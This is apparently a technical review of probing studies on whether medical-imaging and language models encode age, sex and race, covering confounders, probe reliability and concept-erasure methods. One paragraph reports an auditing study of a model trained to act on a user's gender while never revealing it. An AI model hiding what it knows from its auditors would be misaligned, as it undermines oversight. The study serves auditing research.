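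*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports that networks trained on chest X-rays, eye images and skin images encode age, sex and race. The researchers froze each network and could predict these attributes from the last layer before the output. The result was consistent across tasks and types of image.

A stricter test is to train a network on a single group, so that its training data contain no differences between groups to learn from. In *Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction*, Khara, Trivedi and colleagues (2024) trained one network to grade breast density on mammograms of Black women, another on White women and a third on both. They then retrained only the last layer to predict race. The AUROC was 0.81 for the network trained on Black women, 0.83 for the one trained on White women and 0.79 for the one trained on both. A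 network trained to predict race from the start reached 0.95. These results agree with the single-race experiments of Song and Shmatikov and of Glocker and colleagues.

In real images, though, nobody knows exactly which properties go together, so Hermann and Lampinen (2020) used artificial images in *What shapes feature representations?*. Each image showed one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours, and the three properties varied independently. They trained networks to name one property, then fitted linear probes for the other two.

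Probes could decode all three properties before any training. In AlexNet, an older image network, a probe on the last convolutional layer identified colour perfectly. On a second set of images, of large letters made up of small letters, probes on the same untrained layer identified both the large and the small letter with more than 60% accuracy, compared with 4.3% for guessing. Random weights scramble an image, but different images still tend to produce different activations, so much of the information survives.

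Training then made the target property easier to decode and the other two harder, though they stayed above chance. In these networks, the unneeded information came from the input, and training had only partly removed it. In Glocker and colleagues' work on chest X-rays, however, race was easier to decode from the disease networks than from the random one, so training had made this information more accessible. This may be because features that help with diagnosis, such as the outlines of bones and soft tissue, also differ between racial groups, whereas Hermann and Lampinen's shapes and colours were unrelated to each other.

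A property's complexity also matters. In another experiment, Hermann and Lampinen used strings of 32 ones and zeros. Half of each string contained an easy property that a weighted sum could extract, and the other half contained a hard property that required combining digits non-linearly. The easy property was fairly decodable even when it had no connection to the label, but the hard one was reliably decodable only when the network used it. A network may therefore encode a simple property without being trained to, but encode a complicated one only if training rewards it. Race seems to be partly a simple property, since even a random network preserves some information about it in X-rays.

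### Association with the label

Suppose a network learns to detect a disease in scans of 1,000 patients, and the disease is more common in older people.

| Age group | Ill | Healthy | Share ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60 | 100 | 400 | 20% |
| 60 and over | 300 | 200 | 60% |

Training lowers the log loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the correct answer. If the network could detect nothing useful in the scans, it would minimize the loss by predicting a 40% chance of illness for everyone, for a loss of 0.673. If it could detect only age, it would predict 20% for one age group and 60% for the other, lowering the loss to 0.587. Training therefore rewards features that reveal age. If 40% of each age group were ill, detecting age alone would not lower the loss.

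Knowing a patient's age helps less when the disease is easy to see. If a faint shadow is three times as common in ill people as in healthy people at every age, then by Bayes' rule a younger patient with this shadow has a 43% chance of being ill and an older one 82%. If the scan shows the disease beyond doubt, age adds almost nothing.

Achara et al. (2025), in *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases*, tested whether networks exploit such associations. They trained networks to detect Alzheimer's disease from brain MRI, some on ordinary data and others on data deliberately biased by sex or race. Accuracy for each group changed in ways that indicated shortcut learning, which is reliance on a cue that predicts the diagnosis in the training data but isn't evidence of the disease. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025), from the same research group, found that the parts of the brain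 image that mattered for the diagnosis overlapped with those that mattered for predicting sex or race.

But a stronger association does not always make an attribute easier to decode. Hermann and Lampinen varied how often a second property matched the target, from 10% of images (no connection) to 90%. The second property was generally no easier to decode than in the untrained network, except at 90%, where it was slightly easier. When two properties both predicted the label perfectly, the networks mainly learned the one that had been easier to decode before training, and the other sometimes became harder to decode than it had been at the start.

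In the experiment with strings, networks even relied more on an easy property that matched the label 80% of the time than on a hard one that matched it 90% of the time. This suggests that in medicine, a network may rely on age or sex if it is easier to extract than the signs of a disease, even though the signs are better evidence.

Results from real data are mixed. When Elazar and Goldberg linked race to the emoji label in their tweets, race became easier to recover. In Khara and colleagues' test data, 59% of the examinations of Black women and 48% of those of White women fell into the two less dense categories. The network trained on both groups could have learned this association between race and density, but race was slightly less decodable from it than from the other two networks. An association with the label can make a model encode an attribute more strongly, but the attribute can also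 be decodable without one.

### Predicting text means guessing the author

A language model learns to predict the next word, and different people use different words. Let x be the text so far, w a possible next word and g the group the author belongs to. The probability of w can be split according to who might be writing:

P(w | x) = Σ P(w | g, x) · P(g | x)

The sum runs over all groups. P(w | g, x) is the probability that an author from group g would write w at this point, and P(g | x) is the probability that the author belongs to g, given the text x. Bayes' rule gives P(g | x) as P(x | g) · P(g), divided by the sum of the same product over all groups.

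Suppose there are two equally likely groups. One uses a certain word 4% of the time and the other 1%. At the start of a text, the word's probability is 0.5 × 4% + 0.5 × 1% = 2.5%. Once the word has appeared, the probability that the author belongs to the first group is

(0.5 × 0.04) / (0.5 × 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 0.8

The chance of seeing the word again is now 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 1% = 3.4%. After a second occurrence, the probability of the first group rises to 0.94 and the chance of seeing the word again rises to 3.8%. If the first word had been a different one, the probability of the first group would have fallen only from 0.5 to 0.49.

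The gain is small. Predicting 3.4% instead of 2.5% lowers the average log loss at the next word by about 0.0015, compared with 0.086 for using age in the table above. But a language model trains on trillions of words, and groups use many of them at different rates.

A model could also reach 3.4% without representing the group, by raising the probability of any word that has already appeared. But a single estimate of the group also improves the predictions for all the other words that group prefers, which the simpler rule would not do.

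Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested a general version of this idea. They trained transformers on sequences from artificial sources whose hidden states they knew. Such a source moves between hidden states and emits a token at each step, so the best way to predict it is to track how probable each state is. These probabilities were linearly decodable from the residual stream. They also contained information about the whole future of the sequence, although the transformers were trained only to predict the next token. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) notes that recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time, also represent these probabilities linearly.

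An author's group is like a hidden state that stays the same throughout a document. But real text has many other hidden causes, such as topic, dialect and mood, and a model may track those instead. A probe for gender would then succeed only to the extent that these causes differ between men and women. The match between OLMo's gender readings and its training text fits the theory but does not show whether the model tracks gender itself. The clearest real case of a model learning an author's group is the Claude model whose training data rewarded it for inferring a writer's first language.

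A guess about the user can also help a model answer a question. *Implicit Personalization in Language Models* (Jin, Heil and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who asks what "color" a football is. The spelling suggests an American, so the answer is brown, while someone who writes "colour" probably has a black and white ball in mind. In the paper's causal diagram, the text determines both the meaning of the question and the model's guess about the user, and either can affect the reply. The model could also answer without guessing, by describing both balls.

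### Confounding

The explanations so far assume that the model encodes the attribute itself. A probe can also succeed because of a confounder, another property that is more common in one group. The most detailed test is a 2022 study of heart ultrasound, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*. The researchers trained networks to predict age, sex and race from videos of 99,909 patients at Stanford and 30,762 at Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles. The table gives results for the view that shows all four chambers of the heart and compares each racial group with all other patients.

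| Attribute | Trained and tested at Stanford | Trained at Stanford, tested at Cedars-Sinai | Trained and tested at Cedars-Sinai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex (AUROC) | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Age (average error) | 7.4 years | 9.3 years | 9.7 years |
| Black (AUROC) | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Asian (AUROC) | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| White (AUROC) | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.59 |

The study concludes that predictions of age and sex generalise across institutions, while predictions of race do not. Sex was easy to predict at both hospitals, and predictions of race were close to chance when the network was trained on Cedars-Sinai videos. But the AUROC for sex fell by 0.08 between hospitals, as much as the AUROC for identifying White patients and more than the AUROC for identifying Black patients. The Stanford network also identified Black patients at Cedars-Sinai better than the network trained there, which is odd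 because a network that relied only on peculiarities of Stanford's patients should have done worse.

The researchers then deliberately confounded race with sex and age. They started with training data in which half of the White patients and half of the others were men, then gradually shifted the balance until all the White patients were men and all the others were women. They did the same with age, split at 65. As the imbalance grew, the AUROC for race rose from near chance to about 0.85, matching how well the network could predict age or sex. In the reverse experiment, changing the racial mix hardly affected the AUROC for sex (0.81 to 0.83) or age (0.80 to 0.84).

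At the extreme, race and sex are the same label, so the high score there is expected. A network can use sex to predict race when the two are correlated, but race adds almost nothing to its predictions of sex. This asymmetry suggests that these videos contain little direct information about race.

Sex can explain only a small part of the result in the real Cedars-Sinai data. Men made up 58.5% of White patients and 54.1% of Black patients, so knowing every patient's sex would give an AUROC of only 0.52 for telling the two groups apart. When the researchers balanced sex in the training data, the AUROC for White patients fell only from 0.59 to 0.57.

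Illness is a stronger candidate explanation. Chronic kidney disease appeared in 41% of Black patients' records and 25% of White patients' records, and high blood pressure in 71% and 60%. A logistic regression using only such diagnoses separated White patients from the others with an AUROC of 0.62, slightly better than the video network. Illness could therefore account for the whole result, but the comparison does not show that the network detected illness. The researchers did not match patients on these diagnoses, and they acknowledge that they could not remove every confounder. Most scans at both hospitals came from the same model of ultrasound machine, which may have helped the network transfer from one hospital to the other.

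Recorded confounders explain much less of a model's ability to predict race from chest X-rays. Gichoya and colleagues predicted race far better from the images than from diagnoses, although the diagnostic labels may leave out some effects of illness.

The hospital can also be a confounder, as Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) show in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*. They measured diagnostic accuracy, not how well a probe can predict race. When they pooled data from several hospitals, 40 of 117 chest X-ray classifiers had significantly different AUROCs across racial groups, but none did within either of the two hospitals that recorded race. The median gap in false alarms between the highest and lowest groups also shrank, from 21 per 100 healthy scans to 12 in one hospital and 6 in the other. All the Hispanic test patients came from one hospital and most of the Asian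 patients from the other, so part of the apparent racial gap was a gap between hospitals. The groups' AUROCs may still differ within each hospital, because smaller samples make differences harder to detect.

A probe fitted to the pooled scans would have the same problem, because it could identify Hispanic patients better than chance just by detecting which hospital took the X-ray.

### When the information appears

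Little is known about when demographic information appears during a language model's training. The nearest evidence concerns traits of the characters a model can play. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) examined 17 versions of OLMo-3 7B saved at different points in its training. They had each version continue stories about, for example, an evil character and a harmless one, and took the difference between its average activations for the two. They then steered the model along the resulting direction.

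Usable directions existed after 0.22% of pretraining. They may have existed earlier, but the method works only once the model can write coherent text. The effect of the "evil" direction levelled off after about 12 billion tokens, whereas a direction for humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. The directions also kept changing. The earliest had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the final ones, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

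Even so, directions from early in pretraining could still steer the finished chat model. Fine-tuning changed how strongly they steered the model, mostly at the stage that trains it on pairs of better and worse replies, but did not replace them. The study did not test attributes of authors or users, but if directions for age and gender develop in the same way, they would also form early and survive fine-tuning.

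Evidence on model size is also indirect. Larger models inferred more from Reddit posts in Staab and colleagues' tests. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's probes for stated attributes did worst on the smallest of their four models, but these models came from different developers and differed in more than size.

The type of training seems to affect how clearly image models encode sensitive attributes. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* compared a foundation model with a network trained to detect disease in CheXpert. The foundation model separated patients by sex and race more clearly along the main directions of variation. This fits Hermann and Lampinen's finding that training on one task partly suppresses other information, but the two models may also differ in other ways.

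### Separating the explanations

For image models, the explanations predict different results when researchers change the training data.

| Explanation | No link between attribute and label | Stronger link between attribute and label | Groups matched on illness, hospital and scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared features | Still decodable | Little change | Still decodable |
| Association | No more decodable than before training | More decodable | Still decodable if the link remains |
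| Confounding | Decodable if the confounder is | Depends on the confounder | Close to chance |

The gender classifiers that revealed race fall in the first column. Gender and race were almost unrelated in those photographs, which favours shared features as the explanation. The heart study is closer to the third column, but only for age and sex.

One experiment could cover all three columns. Researchers would take chest X-rays from one hospital and one type of scanner, and match the racial groups on age, sex and illness. They would train the same network several times from the same random weights, each time choosing patients so that race had no link, a moderate link or a strong link to the diagnosis. They would then probe each trained network, and the untrained one, on the same balanced set of new patients. If race were easier to decode after training even when it had no link to the diagnosis,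 shared features would be the likely reason. If it became easier to decode as the link grew stronger, that would point to association. If matching the groups reduced the probe's accuracy to chance, the signal found before matching would have come from confounding.

Experiments on text need a different design, because the label is the next word and almost anything about an author helps to predict it. Researchers could generate artificial documents by two groups of authors who use words at known rates, then train one model on documents by single authors and another on documents in which the author changes at random with every word. Both models would see each word equally often, but only the first could improve its predictions by inferring the author's group. If a probe could identify the group equally well from both models on the same new single-author documents, the group would be decodable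 for some reason other than its usefulness for prediction during training.

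## How far can a probe's result be trusted?

Both proposed experiments would rely on probes, which can mislead. A probe can score well even when the model has computed nothing of interest, and it can miss information that the model encodes.

### Probes that learn the task themselves

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for whether a probe is learning a task itself instead of reading the answer from a model's representations. They used ELMo, a language model that gives each word in a sentence its own representation, and trained probes to predict the word's part of speech from 45 options. As a control task, they assigned every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and used it wherever the word appeared, so "cat" might always be labelled a verb. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only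 by recognising each word and memorising its label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large neural network beat the linear probe by 0.1 points on the real labels. But it did almost as well on meaningless ones, so memorising words could account for much of its accuracy. Shrinking its hidden layer made memorising harder and barely reduced its accuracy on the real labels. Judging probes by selectivity, the gap between their accuracy on real and meaningless labels, can also change which layer seems to encode a property best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second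 (97.2% compared with 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 compared with 31.4).

Control tasks also have faults. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but has only one label in the control task, which makes the control an unnaturally simple memorisation task. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one method scored 74.5% on random labels, which made it look like the least selective in the comparison, although another test had suggested the opposite. The difficulty is that a representation that identifies a word also contains enough information to predict any label that depends only on that word, even a random one.

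*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as a baseline for probes. Studies of people have to adapt it. If each patient gets a random label and the test patients are new, no probe can predict those labels better than chance, so the control is useless. The random labels must instead be assigned to something that appears in both the probe's training and test data, such as first names or hospitals.

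*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the control this way. Its probes predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning will help it reach the right answer. Activations from early steps help more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting the step. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among activations from the same step. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. A study of race in X-rays could likewise shuffle the race labels within each hospital. A probe that only recognised the hospital would do as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones.

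### Why untrained networks score well

Glocker and colleagues found that a random network can achieve more than half the gain over chance at predicting race that a network trained to detect disease achieves. Kutluozen and colleagues give a mathematical reason for this by proving that a linear probe can recover any sufficiently smooth property of the input from enough random features. In their simulation, a probe recovered two hidden coordinates almost perfectly from an untrained network only about 100 units wide.

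One experiment used drawings of people and animals to compare the image model DINOv3 with an untrained copy. It measured how well probes predicted each figure's position with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. With the same fixed penalty on large weights, the probes scored 0.88 on the trained network and 0.33 on the untrained one. Tuning the penalty for each network raised the scores to 0.91 and 0.66. An untrained network's activations vary little, so a probe needs large weights to use them, and the fixed penalty had hidden much of the information about position that they contained. A comparison with an untrained network can therefore exaggerate the effect of training if the researcher doesn't tune the penalty for each probe.

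Kutluozen and colleagues also tested the reverse, predicting the activations from the labels and calculating how much of the representation's total variance the labels explained. In the earlier example, where sex lies along a weak third direction, the label explains only about 0.5% of the variance. A single label can explain at most the share of variance along the strongest direction, which is about 50% here, so sex explains about 1% of that maximum.

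They applied the test to 20,000 of the CelebA photographs, using 40 yes-or-no labels.

| Model | Probe R² | Variance the labels explain | Most that 40 labels could explain | Share of that maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, trained | 0.39 | 17% | 61% | 28% |
| DINOv3, untrained | 0.07 | 7% | 98% | 7% |
| CLIP, trained | 0.41 | 19% | 69% | 28% |
| CLIP, untrained | 0.12 | 11% | 100% | 11% |

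The probes here were fitted with a fixed penalty, so their scores may understate what the untrained networks contain. The test also treats the 40 labels together, so it does not show how much of the variance age or sex alone explains.

A low score on the reverse test doesn't protect privacy, because anyone with an accurate probe can still infer a person's sex. But it is evidence against the claim that a model organises faces mainly by the labelled attributes. A high score doesn't prove that a model learned the attributes in training, either. On images of simple shapes, the labels explained 61% of the variance in an untrained DINOv3 and only 9% in the trained one, probably because a shape's position and size determine most of the pixels.

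### When the input gives the answer away

A probe's score can also be high because the input makes the attribute obvious. Garg proposes comparing every score with two reference points. The floor is the best score that simple features of the input allow, without the model. The ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. The gap between them is the headroom, and a probe's share of it is

U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

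U is 1 when a probe recovers everything the input can reveal, 0 when it does only as well as the simple features, and negative when it does worse.

Garg applied this to Chen and colleagues' probes for user attributes in Llama-2-Chat. To find the floor, he trained classifiers on short sequences of words and letters in the same role-played conversations. For gender, the floor was 0.92 and the better of the two probes scored 0.94. Nobody knows the true ceiling, so Garg set it to 1. Then

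U = (0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92) = 0.25

or 0.27 before rounding. The probe recovers about a quarter of the headroom, but the headroom is only eight points. The 95% confidence interval for the floor runs from 0.89 to 0.94, which would put U anywhere from 0.45 down to 0.

| Attribute | Floor (95% interval) | Reading probe | Control probe | U, reading | U, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.11 | −0.78 |
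| Gender | 0.92 (0.89–0.94) | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.27 | −0.09 |
| Education | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) | 0.96 | 0.93 | −0.24 | −1.17 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.14 | −0.43 |

Every reading probe falls within the floor's interval, and every control probe falls below the floor. The large negative values can reflect small gaps; for education, −1.17 corresponds to about four points. Because there is so little headroom, Garg prefers to compare the scores directly.

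Part of the wording cue comes from the models that simulated the users. When Garg trained the classifiers on conversations generated by GPT-3.5 and tested them on conversations generated by Llama-2-Chat, the floor fell to 0.88 for age, 0.76 for gender and 0.90 for socioeconomic status.

Garg concludes that these accuracies can neither establish nor rule out that Llama-2-Chat has an internal representation of its user. The role-players were supposed to make the attribute visible, so a model with an excellent representation of the user would produce the same scores. According to Garg, a real test needs conversations whose wording doesn't reveal the attribute.

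One stronger test of a probe uses a different kind of evidence from the one it was fitted on. Garg gives the example of a published probe for whether a statement is true. It was fitted on comparisons of numbers and was 97% accurate on Spanish–English translations, while a classifier based on wording was at chance. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's test with first names has a similar design. A wording-based classifier trained on statements like "I'm a woman" has no information linking the name Mary to women, so its accuracy should be near 50%. The success of Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's probes with names is therefore better evidence that a model connects a cue with gender than Chen and colleagues' accuracies are, although any language model would have learned the common associations between names and gender.

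*Probing Implicit Bias Risk Framing in Language Models* tested another distinction across sources. Its probes classified prompts by whether they mentioned someone's demographic group as an administrative detail or as something that might subtly affect a decision. On prompts from a different generator, the probes had an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.82 for a classifier that only counted words. This closed about 61% of the gap between the word-count classifier and a perfect score of 1.

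Headroom can disappear because the floor rises, which happens when simple features already give the answer, as in the role-played conversations. It can also disappear because the ceiling falls, which happens when even the full input reveals little, as when a user only asks for a pasta recipe. Garg demonstrated the second case with small transformers that combined the results of several studies, a task for which he could calculate the floor and ceiling exactly. On a new kind of data, the probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. U rose slightly, from 0.78 to 0.82, so the lower score was not evidence that the representation had failed. The weak probe results that Neplenbroek and colleagues got from real conversations may also be due to a low ceiling, but nobody has measured the ceiling for those conversations.

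The same calculation can use an untrained network's score as the floor. For White patients in Glocker and colleagues' X-rays, the untrained network scored 0.70 and the network trained on disease scored 0.78. A network trained on both disease and race scored about 0.17 higher than the disease network, which suggests a ceiling of at least 0.95. Training on disease therefore closed at most about a third of the gap between the floor and the ceiling.

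### How a probe misses an attribute

A researcher who probes the wrong layer may find nothing. In *Probing Implicit Bias Risk Framing in Language Models*, the best layer differed between the Llama and Qwen models, and Neplenbroek and colleagues' probes beat their baselines only in some later layers. Trying every layer avoids this problem, but the best of 40 scores will be partly luck. When Garg probed a game-playing model, he fitted the probes on 60% of the games, chose the layer using another 20%, and calculated the final score on the remaining 20%.

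That model, Othello-GPT, also shows how a linear probe can miss information stored in an unexpected form. It learned to predict moves in Othello, a board game in which players place black and white discs and flip each other's. Garg's linear probe for whether each square was black, white or empty was 74% accurate, worse than the 80% that comes from knowing only who placed each disc and ignoring the flips. A nonlinear probe reached 89%. A linear probe reached 99% when the labels were instead "mine", "theirs" and "empty", from the view of the player about to move.

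This happens because whether a disc is black depends on the product of two values, which no weighted sum of them can reproduce. Let m be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it doesn't, and let t be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black exactly when m × t = +1. A study of users could fail in the same way if a model stored, say, whether two people in a conversation have the same gender, but not the gender of each.

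Too few examples can also hide an attribute. When a probe reads far more activations than there are people in the data, most of the weights that fit the data perfectly will do badly on new people. When Hewitt and Liang cut the number of training sentences, their part-of-speech probes memorised less and lost little accuracy, but probes for a harder property, which word in a sentence depends on which, became much less accurate. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that an attribute is absent, especially if the researcher has not shown that the same probe can find a comparable attribute with the same amount of data.

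### Different cues for the same group

Labels such as "Black user" often depend on a single cue, such as a name. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested whether different cues for the same group have the same effect. They gave three language models 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice, such as whether to see a doctor about unexplained weight loss. Some requests came with a note of the user's name ("Tyrone") or group ("a Black male"), and others followed a conversation with a member of the group. The team also translated requests into African-American English.

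For each cue, they measured how the answers changed compared with the same requests without the cue. They then calculated how closely these changes matched across cues.

| Cues for the same racial group | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Names from two different lists | 0.99 |
| Names and stated group | 0.84 |
| Earlier conversations and other kinds of cue | 0.70 |
| Dialect and other kinds of cue | 0.49 |

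The correlation averaged 0.98 when the team kept the type of cue the same and changed the group from Black to White, so the type of cue mattered more than the race it signalled.

The choice of cue can reverse a conclusion about bias. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two cues led to opposite conclusions about whether Black or White users got the more favourable answers. The same was true for gender. An audit with only one cue would have produced a different result from most cues 32% of the time for race and 23% for gender.

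The team also asked the models to guess the user's race. Llama 3.1 8B correctly identified 99.4% of Black users when the note stated their race, 14.5% from dialect and less than 2% from earlier conversations. OLMo2 7B never guessed "Black" from dialect, yet dialect changed its answers more than any other model's. It may have inferred race without stating it, but the study did not examine activations to check. The requests translated into dialect also had simpler sentences, and reading level predicted the answers in all nine combinations, so the model may have responded to the style alone. The dialect comparison is also less balanced than the others, because the requests for White users were the originals in standard English.

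A probe's accuracy on one cue does not show that it has found the attribute itself. If a race probe fitted on names fails on dialect and stated identity, it has found a direction for names, not race. Hu and colleagues' direction for White patients had a similar problem, since it pointed to Russia.

### Attributes that nobody labelled

Even a perfect probe can find only attributes that someone thought to label. If nobody collects labels for pregnancy or immigration status, no probe will reveal that a model encodes them.

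Sparse autoencoders search for directions without labels. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a long list of directions, d₁ to dₙ, and rebuilds each set of activations h from a few of them:

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

Training minimises the error in rebuilding h plus a penalty on the number or total size of the strengths z₁ to zₙ, so almost all of them are zero for any given input. A person or another language model then reads the texts in which a direction is most active and describes what they have in common. One direction might be active when a user seems to be pregnant, even though nobody was looking for that. But the description can be wrong, one attribute can be spread across several directions, and someone still has to notice the relevant direction among thousands.

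Researchers can test a tool that describes a model's active features by using it on a model with a known secret. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes a model trained to answer as if it knew the user's gender but never to reveal it. An auditor, itself a language model, guessed the gender either from the prompt and reply alone or with the feature descriptions as well. Comparing the guesses made with and without the descriptions shows whether they help. But the auditor's instructions named gender as the secret, so the test doesn't show whether an auditor would have thought of gender on its own.

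Working backwards from an answer has a different weakness, because it can pick out neurons that help the model produce the answer but encode nothing about the user. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* traced a model's guesses about a user to the neurons that contributed to them. One neuron it lists for gender responds to the word "gender" in the infobox template.

Another approach is to ask questions about the activations in ordinary language. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) used examples of correct answers to train a language model, called a decoder, to answer such questions from another model's activations. At the research lab Transluce, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) applied the method to user attributes in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*.

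Choi and colleagues first needed to know what the model had assumed about a user, which may differ from the truth. They inferred this assumption, which they call a revealed belief, from the model's answers to related questions. For example, if a user asks where to renew a driving licence and the model names an office in Tokyo, it has apparently assumed that the user lives in Japan. The researchers trained decoders on up to about 110,000 examples in which background instructions contained information about the user and the model's answer reflected it. The decoders received activations only from the user's question, so they couldn't read the attribute directly from the instructions.

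The decoder was trained on 74 attributes, such as how often the user exercises, but not on six others, including gender and age. On most tests of untrained attributes, it did about as well as asking the model directly, or better. On real conversations from the PRISM collection, the decoder for Llama 3.1 8B matched users' self-reported gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% for asking directly. It matched the model's revealed belief 73% of the time, more often than a linear probe trained on self-reported gender did. However, the probe had less information because it used activations from only five tokens.

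The decoder for the 70B model matched self-reported gender 47% of the time, compared with 26% or 6% for asking the model directly, depending on the format. But in Neplenbroek and colleagues' baseline, always naming PRISM's largest gender group was right 49.8% of the time. Unless the two samples differ considerably, the decoder did no better than that baseline.

Revealed beliefs are hard to measure too, because the follow-up question can bias the answer. When the team asked Llama to write a story about the user, the main character was almost always female. For real conversations, they found only two questions without a strong bias, and these worked only for gender in the 8B model.

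Choi and colleagues also adjusted the activations until the decoder gave a different answer about the user, then checked whether the model's behaviour changed to match. It did when the decoder read all layers. When the decoder read only one middle layer, its answer changed but the model's behaviour changed much less. A decoder can therefore read an attribute accurately from information that isn't enough to control the model's behaviour. Holmov and colleagues similarly wrote altered beliefs back into a model to check what they had read, though their method starts from a fixed list of attributes.

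A decoder can in principle answer open questions, such as what the model mainly assumes about the user. But the accuracies above come from multiple-choice questions about a named attribute, so they do not show how often a decoder would mention an attribute nobody asked about. *Predictive Concept Decoders* uses one network to compress the activations into a short list of concepts and another to answer questions using only that list. A researcher can therefore inspect the list without asking a question, and the paper reports that the method accurately reveals hidden user attributes.

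### What a convincing probing study reports

- The source of the labels, the number of people in each group, and the score for always naming the largest group.
- The layer, token position and type of probe, and how the researchers chose them without using the final test data.
- The score of the same kind of probe, tuned separately, on an untrained copy of the model.
- The score on control labels that follow a likely shortcut, such as a name or hospital.
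- The floor from simple features of the input, with its margin of error, and an estimate of the ceiling if possible.
- Results for new people, other institutions and at least one cue that the probe was not fitted on.
- An intervention on the model itself, if the study claims that the model uses the attribute.

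## How is an attribute removed from a representation, and what remains?

A researcher who has found an attribute with a linear probe can use the probe's weights to remove it. If the weights give a direction that separates women from men, she can edit the activations so that everyone's activations have the same value along that direction. Researchers call such edits concept erasure. The adversarial censoring of 2018 and 2019 retrained the network, whereas most later methods edit the representations of a trained model.

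### Removing one direction at a time

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which repeats three steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the activations h, and scale its weights w to length 1.
2. Subtract the part of each h that lies along w: h′ = h − (w · h) w.
3. Train a new classifier on the edited activations, and stop when it does no better than always naming the largest group.

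After the second step, w · h′ is zero for everyone, so the old classifier makes the same prediction for everyone. The method is named after the classifier's nullspace, the set of points where w · h is zero.

One round is enough for Ana, Bea, Carl and Dan, whose sex showed in the difference between two activations. Ana (5, 4) and Carl (4, 5) both move to (4.5, 4.5), while Bea (2, 1) and Dan (1, 2) both move to (1.5, 1.5). The sums are still 9 for Ana and Carl and 3 for Bea and Dan, so their diagnoses do not change.

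Real representations need many rounds because many directions each carry some of the information. Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on GloVe word embeddings, which give each word a fixed list of numbers, using the 15,000 words most associated with men or women. Before erasure, a linear classifier separated the two groups perfectly. Its accuracy fell to 54.4% after ten rounds and 49.3% after 35. Removing ten directions chosen by people, such as the difference between "he" and "she", reduced accuracy only to 80.7%.

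Each round also deletes a dimension, along with anything else the model stored there. To hide gender in the language model BERT's embeddings of short biographies, the team trained 300 classifiers, one per round, on embeddings with only 768 dimensions. Accuracy at predicting each person's profession fell from 80.9% to 75.2%.

INLP takes so many rounds partly because a classifier's weights may not point along the line between the two groups' averages. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) removed only the direction between the averages. This single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and it changed fewer of the words' nearest neighbours.

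### Making the group averages equal

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that no linear probe can do better than a constant guess if, and only if, every group has the same average activations. Performance here is measured by log loss or any other convex loss (one where the loss of an average prediction is never more than the average of the losses).

The proof in one direction is short. A linear probe's score is a weighted sum, so its average over a group equals the score of the group's average point. With a convex loss, the group's average loss is therefore at least the loss at that point. If all the groups share the same average point, the probe can do no better than giving everyone the same score.

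Many edits make the averages equal. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the linear edit that does so while changing the activations least, measured by the mean squared change:

r(h) = h − W⁻¹ P W (h − μ)

Here μ is the average activation over everyone. The edit has three stages:

- **Whitening.** W rescales the centred activations so that they vary equally in every direction and are uncorrelated.
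- **Projection.** P keeps only the part that lies along the line between the whitened group averages. With more than two groups, it keeps the part in the space those averages span.
- **Return.** W⁻¹ converts this part back to the original scale, and the formula subtracts it from h.

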